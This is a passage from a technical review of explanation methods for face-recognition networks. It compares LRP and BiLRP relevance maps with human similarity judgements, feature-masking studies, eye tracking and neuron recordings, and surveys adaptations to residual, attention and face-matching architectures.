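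The VGGFace and ImageNet networks gave different second choices for 95 of the 101 people. For these 95, Crawford and colleagues asked 46 observers on Amazon Mechanical Turk which of the two faces looked more like the target. The observers preferred the VGGFace choice 51.8 per cent of the time, with a standard error of 0.77 points (t(45) = 2.345, p = 0.023).

On many individual faces, the observers agreed strongly with each other, sometimes for the VGGFace choice and sometimes against it. Crawford and colleagues conclude that people use external features, such as the shape of the hair, for some faces and fine differences in the features for others.

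The p value treats the observers as a sample but the 95 faces as fixed, so it doesn't show that the preference would hold for other faces. If the preference varies from face to face with a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, the standard error over 95 faces is 0.92 points, and a lead of 1.8 points is no longer significant. Guessing alone by 46 observers would produce a standard deviation of about 7 points, and the striking differences between faces that Crawford and colleagues describe must raise it well above 9.

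Strong preferences on individual faces are also weaker evidence than they seem, because even if two networks each picked a face at random, one face would often look more like the target and observers would agree on which. Adding a randomly chosen third face to each trial would have shown whether people found either network's choice a good match.

Training may also distort which person the networks rank second. With the softmax loss, each training step lowers a wrong person's logit in proportion to the probability the network gives that person. Training therefore lowers the closest lookalike's logit the most, and the person a finished network ranks second may not be the one whose features are nearest.

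The experiment tests the relevance maps only indirectly. Crawford and colleagues give an example where the ImageNet network assigns relevance to the target's hair and the network's second choice has similar hair, but they made this comparison by eye. A map of the target's logit doesn't explain why somebody else came second. A map of the runner-up's logit for the same photograph would come closer to explaining this, and researchers could check whether observers favour the ImageNet choice more often when that map marks the hair.

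### Faces chosen to make networks disagree

Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, ran a similar but much larger comparison. They trained six VGG-16 networks on different tasks, including one on ImageNet objects and one on identifying people in the VGGFace2 photographs. They then had 864 people arrange pairs of faces, six pairs at a time, by how different the two faces in each pair looked. They correlated each person's ordering with the ordering predicted by each network's internal layers, so the result didn't depend on second choices.

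Half of the sets contained random pairs, and half contained "controversial" pairs, optimised to make the networks' predictions differ. For the same purpose, the earlier study selected the 95 faces on which two networks disagreed, but it could only use faces already in the dataset.

Which network best matched human judgements depended on the faces. For random pairs of frontal faces from a 3D face model, no two networks differed significantly. When the pose varied, the ImageNet network did slightly better than the VGGFace2 network on random pairs. With random photorealistic faces, the VGGFace2 network did better than all five others. Over all conditions combined, these two networks did not differ significantly from each other or from a third, which had learned to recover the 3D model's settings from a picture. All three agreed with people much less than people agreed with each other.

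This makes the near tie in the Crawford experiment more believable. But as with the Crawford networks, each combination of pretraining task and images had only one training run. Guo and colleagues also made no relevance maps, and two networks can order faces the same way while using different pixels.

Some of the features people use to compare faces would be hard to see in a relevance map. In *Dynamic presentation in 3D modulates face similarity judgments*, Hofmann, Ciston and colleagues had 2,605 people pick the odd one out of three faces and fitted models to the 323,400 choices. The distance between chin and cheek, the size of the eyes and the shape of the nose dominated the judgements. A map can mark the chin and the cheek, but it can't show that a network uses the distance between them, because it gives each pixel a separate score. A network that compares skin texture in the same two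 places could have the same map.

### Eyebrows, eyes, mouth and nose

Covering parts of a face is a more direct way to find out which parts people need to recognise it. Research with human observers has mostly found that the eyes matter most. According to the summary in *Masked face matching benefits from isolated facial features*, covering the eyes causes more recognition errors than covering the mouth, and the nose, mouth and chin matter less than the upper half of the face. The lower half still helps, though. *The influence of familiarity on memory for faces and mask wearing* describes experiments in which sunglasses and bandanas both lowered memory for unfamiliar faces, with sunglasses having the larger effect, and others in which open-mouthed smiles helped people identify someone.

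Eyebrows received little attention until Sadr and colleagues tested them in *The role of eyebrows in face recognition* (2003). Removing the eyebrows from familiar faces disrupted recognition more than removing the eyes.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied the same question with a network in *Understanding of facial features in face perception*. They trained a ResNet-101 to identify 512 people, repeating the training on three different sets of photographs, and then masked one feature at a time by setting the pixels in a rectangle over it to zero. The photographs were 112 pixels square, so a mask of 800 pixels covered about 6 per cent of the picture. They also made Grad-CAM maps, rather than LRP maps, and measured the average weight on each feature on a scale from 0 to 255. The table gives averages over the three datasets.

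| Feature | Pixels masked | Fall in accuracy from 86.5% (points) | Grad-CAM weight on the intact face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyebrows | 400 | 43.0 | 61.5 |
| Eyes | 800 | 30.1 | 69.3 |
| Mouth | 800 | 20.3 | 71.5 |
| Nose | 800 | 14.5 | 71.2 |
| Random place | 400 or 800 | 6.0 | – |

The drops in accuracy rank the facial features in the same order as the human findings, but the Grad-CAM maps rank the eyebrows last. Someone who saw only the maps would have concluded that this network, unlike people, hardly relies on eyebrows.

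When Zhang and colleagues masked the eyes, mouth or nose, the weight on that area fell, as if the network were relying on other features instead. When they masked the eyebrows, the weight there stayed about the same. They suggest that the network can't compensate for missing eyebrows, but call this explanation speculative. A simpler possibility is that Grad-CAM maps are too coarse to separate a thin eyebrow from the forehead above it and the eye below.

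The mask itself may also cause some of the loss in accuracy. Heavily blurring the eyebrows reduced accuracy less than blurring any other feature, and the eyebrows ranked as most important only when they were replaced completely. A rectangle of zeros above the eyes might act like a strange new eyebrow. However, the eyebrows still ranked first when Zhang and colleagues trained networks on masked faces and when they switched to VGG-16 or ResNet-50. The ranking is therefore fairly reliable, though the size of the effect is less so.

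No single ranking of features can be complete, because the effects of masking them don't simply add up. Covering the eyes and mouth together lowered accuracy by 63.0 points, more than the 50.4-point sum of the separate drops. Covering the eyebrows and eyes together lowered it by 54.5 points, much less than the sum of 73.1, because the two masks caused many of the same errors. Relevance does add up across regions, so no relevance map can match both results.

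Although people and networks share the same ranking, they may not lose the same amount of accuracy. *The effect of face masks and sunglasses on identity and expression recognition* reports that, in matching tests, real face masks lowered people's accuracy by 3.5 per cent for familiar faces and 7.5 per cent for unfamiliar ones. These figures can't be compared directly with the falls in the table because people only had to decide whether two pictures showed the same person, whereas the network had to pick one name out of 512.

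Familiarity matters for the Crawford experiment too. People depend more on internal features to recognise faces they know well, and the observers recruited online presumably didn't know the members of a university community shown in the photographs. Friends of those people might have preferred the VGGFace choices by a wider margin.

### Where people look

Eye tracking produces a human heatmap that can be compared with a relevance map. A fixation shows where someone pointed their eyes, but people can also use what lies beside that point. For example, they rarely look straight at the eyebrows but can still use them. Sano, Shi and Kawabata, in *The differences in essential facial areas for impressions*, compared gaze with a network's explanation maps for first impressions of faces. People looked mostly at the eyes, nose and mouth, while the network's maps also marked the eyebrows and the brow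 ridge. This difference alone doesn't prove that the network used something people ignore.

Direct comparisons of LRP face maps with human fixations are hard to find. *Using Human-like Mechanism to Weaken Effect of Pre-training Weight Bias* (2023) compares a face-recognition network with human eye tracking, but it uses LayerCAM, a method related to Grad-CAM that produces finer maps, instead of LRP. It also reports relatively little work in the area. *Machine Learning Techniques for Simulating Human Psychophysical Testing* compares Grad-CAM maps with human fixations on two versions of low-resolution faces, with five people for each version.

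*Matching Representations of Explainable Artificial Intelligence and Eye Gaze for Human-Machine Interaction* (2021) compares LRP maps with human gaze, but in driving scenes rather than on faces. In one scene, a driver waiting at a junction was looking at a traffic light. The LRP map of a VGG-16 trained on driving highlighted the light along with other traffic-related areas, but the light was almost undetectable in the map of a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet. All the LRP maps were far more diffuse than human gaze, and the authors doubt that LRP alone can predict where people look. Even the maps from a network with random weights showed rough outlines of the scene.

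A study of this kind on faces would need a strict baseline, because nearly everyone looks near the middle of a cropped face, and any map centred on the eyes and nose would match gaze to some degree. A useful map should match the gaze recorded for its own photograph better than the gaze recorded for other photographs of similar faces.

### Neurons in the amygdala and hippocampus

*Encoding of facial features by single neurons in the human amygdala* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2021) compared a network's maps with the responses of brain cells. The researchers recorded neurons in five epilepsy patients who had electrodes in the amygdala and hippocampus for medical reasons, and tracked the patients' eyes as they viewed 500 photographs of 50 celebrities. Of 365 neurons, 74 responded differently depending on whether the patient was looking at the eyes or the mouth. Of these, 55 fired more for the eyes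 and 19 more for the mouth.

The researchers used a VGG-16 trained on faces to make what they call saliency maps of the features that identify each person. For each neuron, they correlated the firing rate during a fixation with the map's value at the point where the patient was looking. The article doesn't name the attribution method used to make the maps, so the result can't count as evidence about LRP.

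For the 74 feature-selective neurons, the average correlation was 0.04 for fixations on the eyes and mouth (p = 0.00006) and 0.015 for fixations elsewhere (p = 0.13). Cao and colleagues conclude that these neurons encode which features are important for identification. The correlation for the eyes and mouth is reliably above zero, but a correlation of 0.04 accounts for less than 0.2 per cent of the variation in firing. The standard deviation between neurons was 0.07, so more than a quarter of them probably had negative correlations.

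Another possible explanation is that the analysis pooled fixations on the eyes with fixations on the mouth, although the researchers had selected these neurons because they respond differently to the two. If the map gives the eyes higher values on average, neurons that prefer the eyes will tend to show a positive correlation and neurons that prefer the mouth a negative one. Since the eye neurons outnumber the mouth neurons by almost three to one, the average correlation could be positive even if no neuron responds to how informative a particular person's eyes are. Cao and colleagues avoided this problem when they tested whether brightness explained the responses, because they analysed the eyes and mouth separately. Doing the same for saliency would have made that result much more convincing.

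The choice of explanation method can also change the result of comparing people with networks. *Explainable Emotion Decoding for Human and Computer Vision* (2024) looked for brain areas that are more active when viewers of the film *Forrest Gump* and a network focus on the same part of the picture. The areas differed between networks and between explanation methods, which made them hard to interpret.

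### Networks trained on human choices

Another approach is to train a network on human judgements and see how its relevance maps change. *Explainable AI methods for human-aligned face perception* (Gihlein, 2026) applies LRP to a VGG-Face network that Hofmann and colleagues had fine-tuned on the odd-one-out choices. It compares how much relevance falls on the eyes, nose, mouth and other regions in this network and in a control with the same architecture, which learned from similarities computed by the original VGG-Face network instead of from human judgements. The project's repository describes this design but gives no findings.

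The control makes this design better than comparing one network's map with human gaze, because both networks perform the same task on the same faces. If their maps differ, the human choices are the likely cause. If the maps are alike, the networks may use the same regions, or the LRP rules in the convolutional layers may hide a difference that arises in higher layers. Masking the same regions of the photographs shown to both networks and to people would help distinguish these two cases.

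## Extending the method to face matching and newer architectures

The LRP maps discussed so far mostly explain networks that choose from a fixed list of classes, but face recognition systems in use are usually matchers, which have no such list. *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks* (2026) lists a typical current matcher, AdaFace, which uses a residual network called iResNet-101 to turn each face into 512 numbers.

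Matchers do have identity scores during training. With the CosFace loss, which *Face Identity Unlearning for Retrieval via Embedding Dispersion* (2025) uses, the network has a weight vector for every person in the training set. Its score for a person depends on the cosine of the angle between that person's vector and the photograph's embedding. These vectors can't be used to score someone who was not in the training set.

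A second photograph can take the place of the missing weights. If $\phi(x)$ is the embedding of photograph $x$ and $\phi(x')$ that of a reference photograph, their dot product is

$$y = \sum_m \phi_m(x)\,\phi_m(x') .$$

This has the same form as a logit without a bias, with $\phi_m(x')$ as the readout weights. LRP can start from $y$ and divide it among the pixels of $x$.

Computing the maps from embeddings instead of class scores may not change them much. *An Explainable Model-Agnostic Algorithm for CNN-based Biometrics Verification* (2023) made maps with LIME, which perturbs parts of a picture and fits a simple model to the results. For people in the training set, the average maps from embeddings marked the same regions as those from class probabilities, though averaging can hide differences between individual photographs.

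Also, a map of $x$ alone can show that the eyes raised the similarity, but not which part of the reference photograph they matched.

### Dividing a similarity among pairs of pixels

Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, addressed this with BiLRP, which gives a relevance score to every pair of pixels, one from each photograph. It can be derived from ordinary LRP in three steps:

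1. Run LRP from each embedding dimension $m$ in the first photograph. This divides $\phi_m(x)$ into pixel scores $R_{im}$ that add up to it.
2. Do the same for the second photograph, which gives scores $R'_{i'm}$ that add up to $\phi_m(x')$.
3. Substitute both sums into the dot product and multiply out.

The result is

$$y = \sum_{i,i'} R_{ii'}, \qquad R_{ii'} = \sum_m R_{im}\,R'_{i'm} .$$

The earlier network with an eye, a nose and a hair pixel can serve as a small face matcher if we use its two hidden units as the embedding. The first photograph has pixel values 1, 1 and 2, and its embedding is (1, 3). Suppose the second has values 2, 1 and 1, which give the embedding (4, 2). The dot product is $1 \times 4 + 3 \times 2 = 10$. LRP-0 divides it as follows.

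| First photograph | Eye in second | Nose in second | Hair in second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye | 8 | 2 | −2 | 8 |
| Nose | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Hair | −8 | 0 | 4 | −4 |

The totals in the last column are the map that LRP gives for the first photograph when the second embedding is used as the weights. In that map, the hair counts against the match. The scores for individual pairs show that the hair in the two photographs supports the match by 4, but the first photograph's hair also has a score of −8 with the second's eye.

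Half of the score of 4 for the hair-hair pair comes from the first embedding dimension, where hair lowers the value in both photographs and the two negative scores multiply to a positive one. The algebra is correct, but it would be misleading to describe the whole score as coming from a feature the network detected in both faces.

Eberle and colleagues originally derived the method from a second-order version of deep Taylor decomposition, using the γ rule. With $\gamma = 0$, it reduces to multiplying each pair of pixel values by the second derivative of the similarity with respect to that pair. This is the pairwise counterpart of gradient times input, and it is noisy in deep networks for the same reason. The scores add up exactly to the similarity only if the network has no biases.

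One test of BiLRP used a network trained to count the matches between two sequences of six digits, so a correct explanation had to connect the matching digits. With $\gamma = 0$, BiLRP found the matches but added spurious negative scores. Setting $\gamma$ to 0.09 removed much of this error and brought the explanations closer to the correct one. The result suggests that a little smoothing helps, though this network had only two hidden layers below its embedding.

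The number of pairs is a practical problem, since two photographs of 224 by 224 pixels have about 2.5 billion. Working with the separate factors $R_{im}$ and $R'_{i'm}$ avoids handling every pair in every layer, but it takes two LRP runs per embedding dimension, or 1,024 for AdaFace. Eberle and colleagues reduced the computation by randomly projecting the features onto 100 dimensions, which requires 200 runs, and by merging the pixel scores into 8-by-8 blocks. The resulting map explains an approximation of the original similarity.

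### Faces in a network trained on objects

Eberle and colleagues applied BiLRP to faces using a VGG-16 trained to classify objects. They measured the similarity of two faces as the dot product of their features after each of the five pooling layers. For one photograph from each of two face datasets, they found the most similar training photograph and explained the similarity. They used larger values of γ near the image and LRP-0 near the output.

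Counting ReLUs and pooling layers, the similarity came mostly from the eyes or the nose when the network's features were taken from layer 31, the last pooling layer, but from more parts of the face when they were taken from layer 17, the third pooling layer. Eberle and colleagues suggested that the top layers might distinguish fine details of the eyes but have lost too much information about the rest of the face to identify people well.

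To test this, they trained linear classifiers to identify people from the features at each layer. The UFI dataset has 605 people, and their version of LFW has 61. The grid sizes in the table follow from the 64-pixel photographs.

| Layer | Grid | Accuracy on UFI | Accuracy on LFW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32×32 | 0.45 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 16×16 | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| 17 | 8×8 | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| 24 | 4×4 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
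| 31 | 2×2 | 0.19 | 0.75 |

This is a good use of relevance maps. They suggested a specific hypothesis about how much of the face contributed to the similarity, which the accuracies alone wouldn't have suggested. A measurement that doesn't depend on LRP then supported the hypothesis, and it was needed because a few example maps couldn't have established the loss of accuracy.

However, the accuracies don't confirm that overspecialisation on objects is the cause. A 64-pixel photograph leaves only four grid positions at layer 31, so the features may instead have lost fine spatial detail. Repeating the test with larger photographs would help separate the two explanations. A coarse grid isn't always so harmful, since accuracy at layer 31 was still 0.96 for 96-pixel historical illustrations.

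The ImageNet networks that Crawford and colleagues used also relied on object-trained features, yet they identified people almost perfectly. The photographs in that study were much more uniform than those in UFI or LFW. Object-trained features can therefore be enough to identify people in an easy dataset, and a relevance map concentrated on the eyes doesn't by itself predict poor accuracy.

### Normalised embeddings

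Current matchers usually compare the directions of two embeddings and ignore their lengths:

$$s = \frac{\sum_m \phi_m(x)\,\phi_m(x')}{\lVert\phi(x)\rVert\,\lVert\phi(x')\rVert} .$$

The lengths cause trouble because they depend on the pixels too. Making an embedding twice as long doesn't change the cosine $s$, so if one differentiates the lengths along with everything else,

$$\sum_m \phi_m(x)\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial \phi_m(x)} = 0 .$$

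Gradient times input would then give a total relevance of zero for both a perfect match and a complete mismatch. Treating the two lengths as constants during the backward pass fixes this. *FAME* does so in its gradient calculation for face matchers. In BiLRP, it means dividing every score by the product of the two lengths. In the small example, the lengths are $\sqrt{10}$ and $\sqrt{20}$, so the scores add up to the cosine of 0.71 instead of 10.

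This restores conservation but doesn't deal with the decision threshold. If a matcher accepts pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.35, the map for a pair scoring 0.40 divides the full 0.40 among the pixels, although the decision depends on the 0.05 above the threshold. The gradient method xSSAB, from *Efficient Explainable Face Verification based on Similarity Score Argument Backpropagation* (2023), does use a threshold. As *FAME* describes it, xSSAB multiplies the two embeddings dimension by dimension and backpropagates the products above a threshold separately from those below it. *FAME* objects that the choice of threshold is arbitrary.

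### Batch normalisation

After training, batch normalisation shifts and rescales a layer's values by fixed amounts, so a convolution followed by batch normalisation is equivalent to a single convolution with different weights and biases. LRP can still give different maps for the two versions.

Suppose two inputs contribute 3 and 1 to a unit, and the normalisation layer subtracts 3, leaving an output of 1. If the relevance is also 1 and passes through the normalisation layer unchanged, the inputs receive 0.75 and 0.25. If the subtraction is instead made part of the unit's bias, which leaves the function unchanged, LRP-0 gives the inputs 3 and 1, and the bias accounts for the remaining −3.

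The usual remedy is to merge the layers first, which *Breaking Batch Normalization for better explainability of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) does for normalisation before or after the activation. For normalisation directly after a convolution, Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, give the merged weights and bias as

$$w_{\text{new}} = \frac{g}{\sqrt{v+\epsilon}}\,w, \qquad b_{\text{new}} = \frac{g}{\sqrt{v+\epsilon}}\,(b-\mu) + h .$$

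Here $\mu$ and $v$ are the stored mean and variance, $g$ and $h$ are the learned scale and shift, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. If the normalisation comes before a convolution that pads its input, the new bias has to vary with position, which an ordinary convolutional layer can't represent. If a ReLU separates the normalisation from the next convolution, the method first swaps the normalisation and the ReLU, and changes the ReLU's threshold to compensate.

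Merging makes the map independent of how the software arranges these layers, but it doesn't guarantee a better map. Pahde and colleagues found that merging generally helped for VGG, ResNet and other architectures, though the effects varied with the measure of quality.

### Residual connections and pooling

A residual network adds the output of each block of layers to a copy of the block's input, carried by a skip connection. At each addition, LRP has to divide the relevance between the block and the skip connection.

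Otsuki, Iida and colleagues (2024), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet*, divide it in proportion to the absolute sizes of the two values. If the skip connection contributes $h_s$ and the block $h_m$, their shares of the relevance $R$ are

$$R_s = \frac{|h_s|}{|h_s|+|h_m|}\,R, \qquad R_m = \frac{|h_m|}{|h_s|+|h_m|}\,R .$$

The shares always add up to $R$, but the rule ignores the signs of the contributions. If the skip connection contributes 5 and the block −3, the output is 2. If $R$ is also 2, the rule gives 1.25 to the skip connection and 0.75 to the block, even though the block lowered the output. LRP-0 would give them 5 and −3. Bach and colleagues had used division by absolute size as an example of a method that conserves relevance without being meaningful.

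Otsuki and colleagues tested their method on a ResNet-50 with photographs of birds and ImageNet objects. To score each map, they added pixels to a blank image and deleted them from the original, starting with the most relevant in both cases, then subtracted the deletion score from the insertion score. On ImageNet, their method scored 54.5, compared with 37.1 for Grad-CAM and 1.1 for their implementation of ordinary LRP.

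Much of that lead comes from a final step that rounds the map to a few levels. In a variant without the full splitting rule, rounding raised the score from 37.6 to 51.0. The test uses only the ranking of the pixels, and rounding can change that ranking only by creating ties, so the gain must come from the order in which the software happens to remove or insert tied pixels. Without rounding, the variant scored almost the same as Grad-CAM. The method also uses the z-plus rule throughout, and it was tested only on maps for the correct class, so the tests don't show whether its maps would distinguish between two similar people.

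*Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) traces most of the artefacts it examines in ResNet maps to the skip connections that change the grid size, rather than to the pooling layers that Crawford and colleagues blamed. Spreading relevance from a small grid back onto a larger one can leave a visible pattern, especially if the skip connection carries far more relevance than the block it bypasses. The paper proposes rescaling the relevance on each path so that its sum is the same at both ends, then adding the relevance from the two paths.

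Otsuki and colleagues treat both maximum and average pooling as linear layers and apply z-plus to them. Average pooling before the output may matter less for faces because, according to *FAME*, face recognition networks normally skip it. They pass the whole final grid to the embedding layer, so each position keeps its own weights. In this respect they are more like VGG-16, where composite LRP kept some class sensitivity, than the ResNet-50 where it failed. Composite LRP is therefore worth testing on a matcher, though this similarity doesn't show that it would work.

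In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) applied BiLRP to three residual networks (ResNet-50s) that produce general-purpose image embeddings, using the default LRP settings of the Zennit library. In pictures of people with fish, the similarity between photographs came from the people, and in one of the networks, CLIP, it came specifically from their faces.

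They checked this by training classifiers to name the fish and testing them only on pictures that contained people, with the classes rebalanced. Accuracy fell from 83.1 to 75.6 per cent for Barlow Twins, which is consistent with its map. For CLIP it fell from 86.5 to 83.8 per cent, hardly more than for an ordinary ImageNet classifier, where it fell from 86.2 to 84.2 per cent. The finding about faces in CLIP therefore rests mainly on the maps. None of these networks had learned to identify people.

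### Attention layers

Transformers use attention to combine information from different parts of an image or text. Each output is a weighted sum, $y_j = \sum_i p_{ij} h_i$, whose weights $p_{ij}$ depend on the input. This dependence breaks the conservation of relevance, as do the normalisation layers.

Vasileiou and Eberle (2024), in *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models*, use BiLRP with four adjustments for transformers:

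- They treat the attention weights as constants, which turns attention into a linear layer.
- They treat the denominator in layer normalisation as a constant, much as *FAME* does with the lengths of face embeddings.
- For GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, they assign relevance in proportion to the activations.
- They use LRP-0 in all other layers.

To test the method, they trained a text model to count the nouns two sentences shared. The cosine similarity between the explanations and the correct word pairs was 0.81 for BiLRP, 0.62 for the second-derivative method and 0.67 for a direct comparison of word embeddings. The adjustments therefore helped on a task with a known answer, though matching words is very different from matching faces.

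Holding the attention weights constant also leaves out the effect that pixels have on those weights. If an eye causes a face transformer to attend to the nose, the map assigns relevance to the nose for the information it supplied but none to the eye for directing attention there. Covering the eye could change the match more than its relevance suggests.

### What current matchers are tested with

Most recent explanation methods for face matchers either cover parts of the image or use gradients. *On Black Box Explanation for Face Verification* (2022) removes or adds image regions step by step and records the similarity. xFace, from *Explainable Model-Agnostic Similarity and Confidence in Face Verification* (2022), also covers regions and shows how covering each one changes the matcher's distance between the two faces. Both methods need only the matcher's output, whereas LRP needs all the weights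 and activations, which the supplier of a commercial system may not provide.

*Towards Visual Saliency Explanations of Face Verification* (2023) introduced CorrRISE, which covers random patches and correlates their positions with the similarity score. The paper mentions LRP as earlier work but adapts Grad-CAM for its comparison. *Explainable Face Verification via Feature-Guided Gradient Backpropagation* (2024) describes FGGB, which backpropagates each embedding dimension separately. This resembles the first step of BiLRP but uses gradients instead of relevance.

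In 2026, *FAME* compared several of these methods on three AdaFace networks. Its own method changes a photograph over 500 small gradient steps to make it less similar to the reference, then blurs the accumulated changes into a map. The deletion and insertion scores are areas under the curve of matching accuracy. The table gives results for the largest network, first for faces with sunglasses and then for frontal faces paired with profiles.

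| Method | Sunglasses: deletion (lower is better) | Sunglasses: insertion (higher is better) | Profiles: deletion | Profiles: insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.62 | 77.89 | 74.91 | 85.21 |
| Grad-CAM, element by element | 60.44 | 90.09 | 59.26 | 94.36 |
| CorrRISE | 58.39 | 91.24 | 56.31 | 96.07 |
| FGGB | 58.09 | 83.71 | 58.66 | 90.85 |
| FAME | 56.12 | 92.07 | 55.82 | 96.24 |

Standard Grad-CAM performs poorly because it averages its weights over all positions, which doesn't suit networks that keep positions separate. Random masking does about as well as the gradient method FGGB on the deletion test and clearly better on the insertion test. FAME slightly outperforms CorrRISE, but it finds pixels by changing them until the similarity falls, which is close to what the deletion test measures.

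Covering parts of the image can be slow and unreliable. *Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification* reports that xFace needs 2,260 runs of the network per map and that its scores sometimes drop to chance level. The paper proposes a matcher built from small image patches, which makes similarity easier to trace to parts of the face, and compares it with xFace, xSSAB and an attention-based method.

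Other recent work moves away from pixel maps. *Found in Translation* (2025) covers named parts of the face and lists how much each contributes to the similarity. *Vision Language Model Fusion for Explainable Face Recognition* (2026) cites VerLM, a 2026 system that explains face verification in natural language. A written explanation that mentions the nose is easier to read than a relevance map, but, like the map, it needs to be tested to see whether the matcher used the nose.

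*FAME* and *Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification* don't include LRP in their comparisons, so they don't show whether it would do better or worse on a current face matcher than methods that cover parts of the image or use gradients. The closest comparison on faces is still the inpainting game, where the z-plus form of LRP usually did worse than DISE, which covers patches. Scores for a residual network on birds or ImageNet objects can't show how these methods would compare on face matching.

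Adding LRP to the *FAME* test would take fairly little computation. The test ranks the pixels of one photograph, so it doesn't need all the pairs that BiLRP produces. One backward pass, with the other photograph's embedding as the readout weights, gives the required map. The patches pasted onto LFW faces in the xSSAB paper would make a useful second test, because their positions are known and they raised the error rates of all the matchers tested.
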